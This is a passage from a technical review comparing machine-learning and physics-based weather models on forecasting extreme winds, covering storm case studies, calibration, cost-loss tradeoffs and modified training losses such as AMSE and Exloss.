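Counting the records that each model forecast helps explain these reversals. The miss rate is the share of observed records that the model did not forecast. The false alarm ratio is the share of forecast records that did not occur. Frequency bias is the number of forecast records divided by the number observed, so 1 is ideal. The table combines all five lead times, and its last two columns convert the rates into counts per 1,000 observed wind records.

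| Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 377 | 617 |
| Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 | 42 | 137 |
| GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 | 87 | 187 |
| Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 98 | 55 |

HRES forecast almost exactly the right number of records, but put most of them in the wrong place or at the wrong time. False alarms made up 77% of its threshold-weighted error. Aurora forecast less than a sixth of the right number, but most of those it did forecast were correct, and misses made up 82% of its error. An outcome-weighted score therefore omits HRES's false alarms but fully counts Aurora's misses.

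Zhang and colleagues' forecast-based test may exclude more than half of HRES's false alarms, because it only includes cases where both models forecast a record. In these counts, GraphCast forecast only 274 records for every 1,000 observed, so the test could include at most 274 of HRES's 617 false alarms. This estimate assumes that 2020 was similar to 2022.

Over land, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast missed more records than HRES, and a larger share of the records they did forecast were false alarms. Forecasting records less often would not by itself explain both results. With oceans and Antarctica included, the results fit that explanation better, because all three data-driven models had lower false alarm ratios than HRES (19–38% against 45%) but higher miss rates (63–81% against 47%).

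Some of the misses probably come from comparing ECMWF's analysis to records from ERA5, which has weaker winds. This should affect Pangu-Weather most, because its developers did not fine-tune it on the operational data. But GraphCast's developers did, and it still missed 91% of the records over land, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model can give useful warning of a storm even if it forecasts the wrong wind speed. Suppose a model forecasts 18 m/s before every 25 m/s storm and 10 m/s at all other times. It discriminates perfectly between storms and ordinary weather, but it is badly calibrated because its storm forecasts are 7 m/s too low.

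Biegert and colleagues separated these two properties by splitting the threshold-weighted squared error into three parts:

$$\text{score}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}+\text{miscalibration}$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that is always the average outcome, and it is the same for every model. To find the other two parts, the researchers recalibrated each model by replacing each forecast with the average outcome that followed forecasts of about the same size. Miscalibration is how much this improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one.

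If the values follow a normal distribution, the earlier formula for ordinary squared error, (σ − ρ)² + 1 − ρ², splits into an uncertainty of 1, a discrimination of ρ² and a miscalibration of (σ − ρ)². A full-strength forecast (σ = 1) has a miscalibration of (1 − ρ)², which rises from 0.01 at a correlation of 0.9 to 0.16 at 0.6. HRES should therefore look worse calibrated as lead time grows, even if its storms stay perfectly realistic, because a forecast is calibrated under this definition only if it is a conditional mean.

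Biegert and colleagues found this pattern. HRES's miscalibration rose sharply with lead time and became much larger than that of the data-driven models. Discrimination fell with lead time for every model but was broadly similar across them, though Pangu-Weather was the least informative. They conclude that all four models carry roughly the same information about extremes, and that the rankings differ mainly because the scores treat miscalibration differently. They did not estimate the uncertainty of the separate parts of the scores, so when two models differ only slightly in discrimination, either could be the better one.

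### How much wind recalibration can recover

If forecasts that underestimate wind speed still distinguish storms from ordinary weather, forecasters may be able to correct part of the error. A consistent shortfall, such as the one caused by ERA5's weak winds, is the easiest to correct. For example, if the wind usually reaches 25 m/s when the forecast is 20 m/s, they can add 5 m/s.

When the smoothing comes from uncertainty, recalibration doesn't increase the forecast wind speed, because a forecast that equals the conditional mean is already calibrated. Recalibration can instead attach probabilities, such as a 20% chance of winds above 25 m/s when the model forecasts 18 m/s. These can be enough for a warning, but they don't restore a realistic wind field. Because recalibration treats each grid point separately, it doesn't show which places would have strong winds together or where a front would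 lie.

The potential CRPS also overstates what forecasters could achieve in practice, because the researchers fitted the recalibration to the same cases they scored. This matters most for records. In the June 2026 study that favoured GraphCast, Biegert and colleagues used a 1.5-degree grid, on which 7,320 wind records occurred at 19% of the grid points, or about 1.3 records per affected point. At a point with a single record, a model gets a perfect score if, among its 702 forecasts for the year, the one for that date came closest to the old record or exceeded it by the most, however weak that forecast was.

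They also tried recalibration under more realistic conditions, fitting it to Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts from 2018–2019 and applying it to 2020. For values beyond the 99th percentile, the ranking of the two models mostly held, but both models' scores worsened by more than the difference between them. The method failed completely for records because its distributions contain only values that have already occurred. It therefore gives any new record zero probability, and the two models received identical scores.

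GraphCast's advantage in the June study is also less clear than it looks from the averages. Biegert and colleagues tested for statistically significant differences between the models' forecasts of pressure, temperature, wind and rain at each grid point, again for values beyond the 99th percentile. In 93.5% of cases, no model was significantly better than all the others. The coarse grid also removes fine detail that HRES might have forecast correctly.

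Zhang and colleagues found evidence that recalibrating the data-driven models to forecast stronger winds would not be enough to match HRES. They raised or lowered each model's forecasts by up to 1.5 of that model's standard deviations, and after each shift calculated the precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) and the recall (the share of observed records that the model forecast). At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for wind records at all lead times. Results for Pangu-Weather and FuXi were similar.

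The two approaches differ mainly in how much the correction can vary from place to place. Zhang and colleagues applied the same multiplier everywhere, which can't correct a model whose winds are too weak in only some places. Biegert and colleagues fitted each grid point separately, which can fix that problem but also fits random variation in a single year of data. The models' real potential for forecasting record winds probably lies between the two results.

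### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

How many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more storm depends on the user, so no score can determine it. Economists and meteorologists often describe the choice with a cost-loss model, in which protection costs C and an unprotected user loses L if the storm comes. If protection prevents the whole loss, it lowers the user's expected expense whenever the probability of the storm exceeds C/L.

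*GenCast* (2023), which describes an ensemble model from Google DeepMind, gives the example of heatwave relief supplies that cost one twentieth of the loss they would prevent, a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.05. A false alarm wastes 0.05 L, while a miss costs 0.95 L more than protecting would have, so a miss is 19 times as costly for this user. The threshold-weighted squared error, however, can count a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues warn against treating that factor of three as an economic cost ratio.

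The wind-record counts above allow a rough comparison of the models. A user who takes protective action whenever a model forecasts a record pays C for each hit or false alarm and loses L for each miss. The table gives the total expense per 1,000 observed records, in units of L.

| C/L | HRES | Aurora | Never protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 673 | 910 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 822 | 933 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 1,120 | 979 | 1,000 |

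HRES is the best choice when protection costs less than about a third of the loss, and Aurora is the best choice when it costs between about a third and 64% of the loss. Above that, it is cheaper not to protect at all. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are never the best choice in this calculation because they have high false alarm ratios over land. The figures combine all lead times and use the raw forecasts, so they illustrate the tradeoff but are not a guide for any particular user.

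*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecast* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) found the same tradeoff in some cities in Southern Europe, where HRES suited users with low protection costs and AIFS suited those with higher costs. It also found that the better model depended on the location and on whether the user cared about temperature or wind.

For rare, destructive winds, the most relevant users are probably those whose protection is cheap relative to the loss it prevents. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) explains that, in the cost-loss model, a forecast always has its highest economic value for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, which is very low for a record wind. These users could act when a data-driven model forecasts a wind speed below the record, accepting more false alarms to catch more storms. However,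 Zhang and colleagues' precision results suggest that these users would still get more false alarms than HRES gives for the same number of hits.

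## Single storms examined closely

Researchers compare individual forecasts with the analysis of the same storm to see which part of the storm a forecast lacks. Counts of hits and false alarms don't show this. Researchers can also check whether the forecast winds fit the forecast pressure field, as winds largely do in the real atmosphere.

### Storm Ciarán: the right pressure, the wrong wind

Storm Ciarán killed at least 16 people in northern Europe in November 2023. Its central pressure fell by 34 hPa in 24 hours, and a gust on the coast of Brittany reached 57.5 m/s. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) compared six physics-based forecasts of the storm with forecasts from four early data-driven models: FourCastNet, FourCastNetv2, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. All four data-driven models started from ECMWF's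 operational analysis, two days before the winds peaked.

| | Lowest pressure, 54 hours ahead | Peak 10-metre wind, 48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF analysis | 954 hPa | 34 m/s |
| ERA5 | 954 hPa | 30 m/s |
| Physics-based forecasts | 950–953 hPa | 30–40 m/s |
| Data-driven forecasts | 951–955 hPa | 25–26 m/s |

The data-driven models forecast the track and pressure about as well as the physics-based models, but their peak winds were 8–9 m/s too weak. The peak wind in ERA5, their training data, was 4 m/s below that in the operational analysis, which may explain nearly half of the shortfall. The training data can't easily explain the rest, because a physics-based forecast made with the ERA5 system, on the same coarse grid, did not have this bias.

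The choice of storm doesn't explain the shortfall either. Storms chosen for their severity tend to exceed their forecasts a little, but HRES forecast 36 m/s, and the physics-based forecasts fell on both sides of the analysis. The four data-driven forecasts are not independent, though, because the models were all trained on ERA5 and started from the same analysis.

The University of Reading's press release for the study, *AI weather forecasts captured Ciaran's destructive path* (2024), stated that AI can accurately predict the path and intensity of major storms. For Ciarán, this is true only if intensity means central pressure rather than wind speed.

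Much of the shortfall in wind speed was near the bent-back front, the part of the warm front that wraps around the western side of the storm's centre. The pressure gradient is steepest near the front's tip, and some of the storm's strongest winds blow there. All four models produced this front, but made it too broad and too weak, even compared with ERA5.

In a second set of forecasts, started 24 hours before the peak, the shortfall grew as the storm intensified. Eighteen hours into the forecasts, ERA5's highest winds at the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up, exceeded 46 m/s. GraphCast and FourCastNet were about 2 m/s lower, Pangu-Weather 4 m/s and FourCastNetv2 6 m/s. Six hours later, GraphCast and FourCastNet were 4–6 m/s too low and the other two 6–8 m/s. Uncertainty about the storm's position should be small this early, but even a small position error can blur a narrow front.

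Charlton-Perez and colleagues also tested whether the winds were weak because they no longer matched the pressure field. They calculated the gradient wind, which is the speed at which air would circle the low if the pressure force, the effect of the Earth's rotation and the centrifugal force balanced. After they smoothed out small-scale noise, the strongest gradient winds did not clearly differ between the two kinds of model. The researchers suspect that the shape of the forecast pressure field weakened the winds. But a flaw in the pressure field should have weakened the gradient winds too, so the cause of the weak winds in the Ciarán forecasts remains uncertain.

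Newer models still have this problem. Karmouche and colleagues found overly smooth fronts in AIFS Single's forecasts of storm Amy at lead times of only 42 to 48 hours.

### Storm Poly: a finer grid doesn't bring back the wind

The regional part of Bris has a grid spacing of 2.5 km, about a tenth of the global models' spacing, so a coarse grid can't have weakened its winds in storm Poly. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, Pasquini and colleagues compared Bris with MEPS, a physics-based regional model that uses the same grid and starts from the same analyses.

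Six hours ahead, Bris placed the storm's centre within 17 km of its analysed position, and MEPS within 14 km. The highest 10-metre wind was 23.5 m/s in Bris, 26.1 m/s in MEPS and 26.4 m/s in the analysis. The shortfall of at least 10 m/s described earlier was in the 30-hour forecast of winds about 1.5 km up. Yet over an area of about 1,100 by 1,100 km, Bris had a lower root-mean-square error than MEPS for wind, both near the surface and at 500 hPa, so that score would have favoured the model that missed the most dangerous winds.

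Pasquini and colleagues averaged the wind in rings around each forecast's own storm centre, to separate weak winds from misplaced ones. The Bris winds still weakened as lead time increased from 6 to 42 hours, and so did the gradient wind, which is calculated from the pressure field. In Poly, therefore, much of the wind was missing because the forecast low had become too flat.

Away from the storm's centre, Bris departed further than MEPS from the balance between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation, and increasingly so at longer lead times. Near the centre, however, its winds stayed within about 5 m/s of the gradient wind, while those in MEPS and the analysis differed from it by up to 15 m/s. Such differences are normal in a moving storm. Poly's eastward motion, for example, strengthened the winds on its southern side and weakened them on its northern side, but Bris underestimated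 this contrast.

The two tests probably gave different results because they measured different scales. The first used the raw pressure field, whose fine-scale noise creates false gradients. For the second, Pasquini and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the field, which removed the noise and left only the storm's broad structure. In the raw fields, the Bris winds varied too little at wavelengths of 30–300 km, which include many of a storm's narrow wind bands, and too much at wavelengths below 20 km.

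A third test compared the patterns of horizontal and vertical air motion. Where air spreads out horizontally, air from above or below has to replace it, so the two patterns should match. They did in MEPS and the analysis, but in Bris they matched only in the broad spiral of rising air around the storm.

Averaging the Bris fields over squares 32.5 km wide removed most of the noise and brought the winds much closer to balance. That width is almost the same as the 31 km grid of ERA5, which gave Bris 43 years of training data, compared with only 3.3 years on the fine grid. Pasquini and colleagues suspect that this difference in training data, or the network's internal mesh, caused the noise, and they know of no comparable inconsistencies in coarser models of similar design. However, Charlton-Perez and colleagues also saw unphysical small-scale roughness in all four global models they examined,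 so Bris may be an extreme case rather than an exception.

Poly is only one storm, but a larger evaluation over Norway had similar results. Messori and colleagues report that Bris forecast strong winds there better than ECMWF's physics-based model, but forecast the very strongest winds less well than MEPS.

### Hurricane Helene: a good track and a shallow low

Helene killed at least 249 people in the United States in September 2024, which made it the deadliest hurricane on the US mainland since Katrina in 2005, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Helene* (2025). Sudler, Hill and Homeyer (2026) compared forecasts of Helene from three data-driven models and GFS. Messori and colleagues report that the data-driven models matched GFS on the track but, unlike GFS, predicted low-level winds that were too weak and a central pressure that was too high.

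Unlike in Ciarán, the pressure was wrong as well as the wind. This is probably because a hurricane's pressure drops most steeply within a few tens of kilometres of its centre, so smoothing makes the low shallower as well as weakening the wind around it.

*AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events* (2024) found that a data-driven model's forecasts of Hurricane Florence in 2018 had a central pressure about 10–20 hPa too high at almost all lead times. The paper describes this as consistent with a grid too coarse to resolve the eye. But it measured the error against ERA5, whose grid is also coarse, so resolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

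Data-driven models can forecast an extreme hurricane at full strength. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of about 83 m/s, though it never reached hurricane strength in the AIFS Single forecasts mentioned earlier. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's hurricane model correctly predicted the storm's path and Category 5 intensity a week before landfall, when forecast models disagreed about the path.

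### A cold front with the right timing

Both kinds of model forecast the tracks of Ciarán, Poly and Helene well, so their forecasts differed mainly in strength. Sharpness and position are easier to judge separately in the cold front that crossed the US High Plains on 21–22 December 2022, because one kind of model forecast the front's sharpness better and the other forecast its position better.

*A big chill* (Schumacher, Mazurek and colleagues, 2025) examines an exceptionally sharp front that lowered the temperature at a measuring tower in Akron, Colorado, by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Physics-based models forecast a strong front up to nine days ahead, but its timing changed from run to run. Three to four days ahead, they moved it south too slowly. The data-driven models forecast its timing and location better but did not reproduce the extreme temperature gradient. Short-range physics-based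 forecasts showed the front in detail but made it slightly too slow and too weak. A simulation with a 600-metre grid improved the front's structure but still moved it too slowly.

An invented example shows how these two faults affect squared error. Suppose the temperature drops by 20 °C all at once. A forecast with an equally sharp drop, three hours late, is wrong by 20 °C for three hours, for a total squared error of 1,200 (in °C² times hours). A forecast centred on the right time that spreads the drop evenly over six hours has a total of only 200. The smooth forecast is better for deciding when to bring livestock inside, but it doesn't show that the temperature will plunge within seconds.

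However, the missing gradient is weak evidence that the loss function smoothed the forecast. If the front was moving at 20 m/s, it travelled 200 metres during those ten seconds. A quarter-degree grid spreads the same drop over about 28 km, so even a perfect model on that grid could not have matched the tower's measurements. Comparing the forecast front with the one in ERA5 would be a fairer test.

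According to Messori and colleagues, Schumacher and colleagues speculate that the data-driven models' timing was better because they had learned how fast such fronts typically move. If so, the models might do worse with an unusually slow front.

Physics-based models with fine grids can also forecast winds that are too weak. *WIND-Bench* (2026), a collection of wind measurements from US weather stations, includes the same cold outbreak. HRRR, a high-resolution US physics-based model, underpredicted its winds in the Midwest.

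### Jets over the South China Sea

Smoothing can also affect features that recur in ordinary weather. Li and Du (2026) studied boundary-layer jets, bands of fast wind in the lowest part of the atmosphere, over the South China Sea. Messori and colleagues report that Pangu-Weather had a lower root-mean-square wind error than ECMWF's model but systematically made the jets too weak and too small, while ECMWF's model made them too strong and too large.

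The earlier formula for expected squared error, σ² + 1 − 2σρ, could explain this result. Suppose two models both correlate with the truth at 0.8, but one has 70% of the true variability and the other has 120%. Their squared errors are 0.37 and 0.52. The first model's variability is further from the truth, but its root-mean-square error is 16% lower. When a jet's position is uncertain, a model that makes it too weak can therefore score better than one that makes it slightly too strong. The biases in the South China Sea were systematic, so this study is better evidence of how often the problem occurs than a single storm can be.

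### How far a single storm can be trusted

A single well-studied storm can disprove a general rule. Storm Poly, for example, shows that a fine grid is not always enough to keep storm winds at full strength.

A few storms can't establish how often a fault occurs, though. Even if researchers had picked Ciarán, Poly and Helene at random, finding weak winds in all three would be compatible with models that weaken only 37% of storms, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.37³). But all three storms were unusually destructive, and selecting cases this way leaves out false alarms, which creates the forecaster's dilemma.

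All four models got the structure of the fronts wrong in Ciarán, but Messori and colleagues cite a study of two other European storms in which data-driven models matched HRES on this feature. Results also differ between two studies of the severe freeze in Texas in February 2021. One found that Aurora matched GFS a day ahead but was clearly worse by day 7, while the other found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times. The studies tested different data-driven models against different physics-based benchmarks, so both could be right.

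*Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) addresses the selection problem by including marginal events as well as severe ones. For example, it scores models on both major freezes and marginal winter days. If a model forecasts severe cold too often, its errors on the marginal days can offset its gains on the freezes.

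## Experiments with changed loss functions

A network trained on squared error can lower its loss by weakening any feature it cannot place accurately, so researchers have tried changing the loss function. Some have designed losses that reward realistic variation at every scale. Others have kept an ordinary error measure but given more weight to strong winds and other extremes.

### Separating strength from position

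Subich and colleagues wanted a loss that a network could not reduce by smoothing. They began by rewriting the squared error as the sum of two terms at each wavenumber k, where P is the power of the forecast x or the truth y, and C is their coherence:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k\left[\left(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\right)^2+2\sqrt{P_k(x)\,P_k(y)}\,(1-C_k)\right]$$

The amplitude term, on the left, is zero when the forecast has the right amount of variation at that scale. The coherence term, on the right, is zero when the crests and troughs are in the right places. But the coherence term also contains the forecast's power, so a network can shrink it by weakening the waves, even if it cannot place them any better.

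The adjusted mean squared error (AMSE) replaces the product of the two powers with the larger of them:

$$\mathrm{AMSE}=\sum_k\left[\left(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\right)^2+2\max\big(P_k(x),P_k(y)\big)(1-C_k)\right]$$

When the forecast is weaker than the truth, the true power is the larger of the two, and the network cannot change it, so weakening the forecast further only increases the amplitude term. The table shows both losses for a single scale with a true amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.6.

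| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | AMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Squared error is lowest when the forecast amplitude is 0.6, while AMSE is lowest at the true amplitude of 1. Both are zero only if the forecast equals the truth. AMSE also has no settings to tune, unlike the loss of NeuralGCM, which combines several terms.

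A network could bring a smooth forecast to full strength by amplifying the pattern it can predict or by adding random detail, and AMSE penalises amplification less. Suppose the smooth forecast has a coherence of 0.6 and an amplitude of 0.6, where 1 is full strength. Amplifying it to 1 leaves the coherence unchanged and gives an AMSE of 0.80, whereas adding unrelated noise until the amplitude reaches 1 lowers the coherence to 0.36 and gives an AMSE of 1.28.

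Subich and colleagues compared two forecasts of storm Eunice, which hit north-western Europe in February 2022. Both were made three and a half days ahead, one with the original GraphCast and one with a version they had fine-tuned with AMSE. At scales below about 800 km, the two forecasts had very similar structures, but those in the fine-tuned version's forecast were stronger.

### GraphCast with the new loss

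Subich and colleagues fine-tuned a quarter-degree GraphCast with 13 pressure levels, which its developers had already trained on squared error and adapted to ECMWF's operational analyses. They used analyses from 2016 to 2021, starting with 25,000 updates on single six-hour steps, followed by 7,500 on rollouts that grew to three days. Fine-tuning took about 26 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 26 days), whereas training a model of this size from scratch takes roughly a GPU-year.

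They repeated the same schedule with ordinary squared error and with absolute error, to check whether extra training alone would sharpen the forecasts. Both versions remained much too smooth, though absolute error kept somewhat more detail at scales of 250–1,250 km. Only the loss differed between these runs, so they provide some of the clearest evidence that the loss function causes much of the smoothing. The limited benefit of absolute error is consistent with *Learning to Advect* (2026), a paper on the data-driven model PARADIS, which states that such losses also favour an amplitude ratio close to the coherence, under mild assumptions.

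Subich and colleagues' main result is an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km. The forecasts did become sharper, but the ratio of these figures doesn't measure by how much, because the first marks a loss of power and the second an excess. At five days, the original model had lost 25% of the power at 1,250 km. The fine-tuned model had no clear limit of this kind, because it lost only a little power at middle scales and regained it at finer ones. Subich and colleagues therefore set its limit at about 160 km, where it began to have too much power in longer forecasts. Garg and colleagues cite the change from 1,250 to 160 km as larger than any improvement from a new network design.

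The fine-tuned model also forecast stronger storms. It gave Eunice more realistic winds, and its five-day forecast showed a stronger Hurricane Ian than the original model's, with about the same position accuracy. For tropical cyclones in forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, the original model underestimated winds more as lead time increased. The fine-tuned model's winds stayed about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, and its position errors were not significantly different from the original model's.

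The winds in those analyses are themselves too weak, so AMSE stopped the weakening during the forecast but did not correct the initial deficit. At North American weather stations in winter, the strongest 2% of observed winds began at about 11.5 m/s, compared with about 10 m/s in the analyses. The fine-tuned model's five-day forecasts matched the distribution of wind speeds in the analyses, while the original model's winds were weaker throughout the range, especially in summer. This comparison ignores when and where each wind occurred, so a model could match the distribution while forecasting strong winds on the wrong days.

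### What the extra sharpness costs

Forecasts from the model trained with AMSE gained too much small-scale energy at long lead times. After single-step training alone, the model did worse, with excess energy at scales up to about 450 km and lower coherence at all scales in longer forecasts. Multi-step training still helped with AMSE, mainly by limiting noise and improving accuracy.

It may also have caused the slight smoothing at middle scales. Subich and colleagues suspect that each forecast state must both match the truth and provide a good starting point for the next step. The AMSE formula could also contribute, because it penalises excess power more heavily than missing power. For example, if the true amplitude is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05 and the coherence is 0.6, the forecast amplitude with the lowest expected AMSE is 0.95, not the average of 1.

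Rainfall forecasts improved only slightly at long lead times and worsened at short ones. Rain is often confined to small areas and is never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly.

Subich and colleagues tested the models in lagged ensembles and got mixed results for wind. The table gives the CRPS (lower is better) for temperature and west–east wind about 1.5 km up.

| Fine-tuning | Temperature, day 5 (K) | Wind, day 2.5 (m/s) | Wind, day 5 (m/s) | Wind, day 7.5 (m/s) |
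|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.691 | 0.823 | 1.340 | 1.904 |
| Squared error | 0.664 | 0.819 | 1.335 | 1.886 |
| Absolute error | 0.654 | 0.811 | 1.313 | 1.859 |
| AMSE | 0.653 | 0.832 | 1.341 | 1.882 |

AMSE improved the temperature score by 5.5%, but extra training on squared error had already improved it by 3.9%. For wind, AMSE was no better than the original model until day 7.5, and training on absolute error gave the best results at all three lead times. The AMSE ensembles had more spread, but their averages were about as accurate as before. More realistic wind fields therefore did not clearly improve the probability forecasts for wind.

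The RMSE of a single forecast should also rise. If a forecast has full strength at a scale with coherence C, its RMSE exceeds the lowest achievable value by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+C}}$$

RMSE increases by 3% at a coherence of 0.9, 12% at 0.6, 24% at 0.3 and 41%, Leith's figure, at zero. Most of the variation in global fields is at large, predictable scales, so overall RMSE should increase by only a few percent for the first several days.

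### FastNet tries three changes

*FastNet* describes an independent trial by the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. Their model is a graph network similar to GraphCast but with a coarser grid of points about 104 km apart. They trained it on ERA5 data from 1980 to 2020 and tested it on data from 2022. They changed the loss in three ways, first separately and then together.

| Change to the loss | Average error | Sharpness and noise | Strong winds |
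|---|---|---|---|
| AMSE with added weights | A few percent higher | Much less smoothing, but mesh noise remains | Stronger, with a better-formed Hurricane Ian |
| Gradient terms | Higher | Mesh noise largely disappears | Smoother wind field in storm Ciarán, but the storm is misplaced at day 5 |
| Separate speed and direction | Smaller error in wind speed | Not tested separately | Less bias, but the highest winds are still too weak |
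| All three | Close to the squared-error version | Less smoothing and less noise | Better speed and direction, especially in strong winds |

The developers modified AMSE in two ways. They gave higher wavenumbers more weight, because power falls so steeply towards small scales that errors there contribute little to the total, and they balanced the contributions of different variables. The trial therefore supports the idea behind AMSE on a second model, but not the claim that the formula needs no tuning.

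In forecasts of Hurricane Ian, the squared-error version greatly underestimated the peak winds at an altitude of about 1.5 km, compared with ERA5. Fine-tuning with the new loss restored much of the storm's structure and gave more accurate peak winds at longer lead times. Both versions predicted too high a central pressure, which the developers attribute to the coarse grid.

For a larger sample, the developers selected cases in 2022 where ERA5 had winds above 30 m/s at the same height, the strongest 0.5%. Three days ahead, the two versions had broadly similar errors. Both tended to forecast winds that were too weak, partly because the developers had chosen cases with strong observed winds. The squared-error version more often forecast pressure that was too low together with winds that were too weak, which is physically inconsistent. With the new loss, winds that were too weak more often came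 with a low that was too shallow, and the winds were sometimes too strong. The modest difference between the versions suggests that Ian was an unusually favourable case.

The gradient terms address a different fault. FastNet's forecasts of storm Ciarán contained a honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal mesh. It was most obvious in winds calculated from the pressure field, which depend on differences between neighbouring points. AMSE could not remove the pattern, so the developers added errors in the horizontal gradients to the loss. The gradient of a wave is proportional to its wavenumber, so this also gives small-scale errors more weight. The honeycomb disappeared only when the developers used the gradient terms from the start of training. Adding them during fine-tuning quickly raised the average error, and the pattern faded only after long training.

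Scoring wind speed and direction separately is meant to prevent the weakening that comes from averaging the components of winds from different directions. In the earlier example of a 30 m/s wind from the west or the south, the best forecast then has the full 30 m/s instead of 21 m/s. In FastNet's loss, the speed and a direction vector of fixed length replace the two wind components, and speed has five times as much weight.

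Changing the loss function reduced the tendency to forecast winds that were too weak at all heights, and the benefit persisted three days ahead. In the six-hour forecasts, wind direction became less accurate in strong winds, a trade-off the developers had accepted for more accurate speeds. The highest forecast speeds were still too low, as expected when the speed itself is uncertain.

With all three changes, the model's average error was very similar to the squared-error version's. This is consistent with the expected penalty for sharpness, because the developers computed RMSE on a 1.5-degree grid, which leaves out the finest scales. They describe the combination as a proof of principle and did not search for the best settings.

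### Making extremes count for more

Another way to strengthen forecasts is to multiply the error by a weight w whenever an extreme occurs. Suppose a storm wind y₁ has probability p, and the wind is otherwise y₀. The forecast with the lowest expected weighted squared error is

$$f=\frac{w\,p\,y_1+(1-p)\,y_0}{w\,p+1-p}$$

In the earlier four-cell example, where each cell has a 25% chance of 30 m/s and otherwise has 10 m/s, a weight of 3 raises the best forecast from 15 to 20 m/s in every cell, and a weight of 50 raises it to 29 m/s. The network behaves as if it had trained in a climate with many more storms. It forecasts strong wind in the cell the storm hits, but also in the three it misses.

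Scheepens, Schicker and colleagues (2023) measured this tradeoff for real winds in *Adapting a deep convolutional RNN model with imbalanced regression loss*. Using ERA5 data, they trained a regional network to forecast winds at about the height of wind turbines over central Europe, up to 12 hours ahead. They defined extremes separately for each grid point, so the top 1% of winds at a sheltered place may not be dangerous.

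The study compared ordinary losses with several weighted ones. In two of these, the weight rose from 1 for winds below the median to 50 for the top 1%, either linearly or in inverse proportion to how often winds that strong occurred. Another, called SERA, gave almost no weight to winds below a chosen percentile. The table shows the results for the top 1% of winds in the two test years, with counts per 1,000 observed events.

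| Loss | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 42% | 28% | 419 | 163 |
| Absolute error, linear weights | 41% | 29% | 408 | 166 |
| Absolute error, inverse weights | 58% | 47% | 583 | 525 |
| SERA, from the 90th percentile | 61% | 61% | 614 | 953 |

Inverse weights added 164 hits and 362 false alarms. In the cost-loss model, this change benefits users whose protection costs less than about 31% of the loss it prevents. The threat score, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, rose from 0.36 to 0.38, but it fell slightly for the top 5% and top 10% of winds.

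The weights did little to improve forecasts of the rarest winds. The best of these networks predicted 26% of events in the top 0.1% of winds, about the same as a forecast that repeated the last observed wind.

### Exloss and its successors

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ExtremeCast*, used a milder and more selective weight for global forecasts. Their loss, Exloss, adds a penalty only when the forecast makes an extreme too mild. For a forecast x and truth y, it is

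$$\mathrm{Exloss}=\sum S^2(x-y)^2$$

where S is 100/81 if y is above the 90th percentile and x is below y, or if y is below the 10th percentile and x is above y. Otherwise S is 1. The squared error of an underestimated strong wind therefore counts about 52% more. The derivation in the paper supports a factor of 100/81 on the squared error, which would be only 23% more, so the published formula is stronger than the argument for it.

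Xu and colleagues' argument is also questionable. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to claim that squared error works well only for normally distributed data. But the conditional mean minimises squared error for any distribution, and predicting that mean weakens uncertain peaks in normally distributed data too.

The system also contains a diffusion model, a generative network that adds detail, and a sampling step called ExBooster, which needs no training. ExBooster makes 50 copies of a forecast map and adds random noise to each. It then sorts the values from all the copies together and divides them in order into groups of 50, one group for each grid point on the map. The grid point with the highest value on the original map gets the middle value of the highest group, the point with the second-highest value gets the middle value of the next group, and so on.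 This widens the range of values on the map but keeps their order, so the strongest westerly wind stays where it was.

The next table shows what each part contributed on day 5. The bias is the average relative error in the high percentiles of the 10-metre west–east wind. The detection score is the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) for the top 0.5% of wind speeds, where 1 is perfect.

| Version | Bias in high percentiles | Detection score |
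|---|---|---|
| Base model | −12.0% | 0.43 |
| Exloss | −7.9% | 0.52 |
| Exloss and diffusion | −5.0% | 0.55 |
| Exloss and ExBooster | −3.7% | 0.58 |
| Diffusion and ExBooster | −3.0% | 0.58 |
| All three | −1.2% | 0.61 |

Exloss clearly helped on its own but added less once the other two parts were present. ExBooster stretches the values but cannot move a storm or find a new one. It still raised the detection score from 0.52 to 0.58, so some of the events that the base model missed were already visible as weaker local maxima. Xu and colleagues do not report false alarms separately, so it isn't possible to tell how many more a user would have to accept.

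More recent work supports keeping the weights small. The developers of HRRRCast, a regional data-driven model, first tried a weight that grew rapidly with intensity, but it produced unrealistically heavy rain and strong radar echoes (*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, 2026). They replaced it with a weight that levels off at 3, which kept the forecasts closer to the original distribution than a limit of 5 did.

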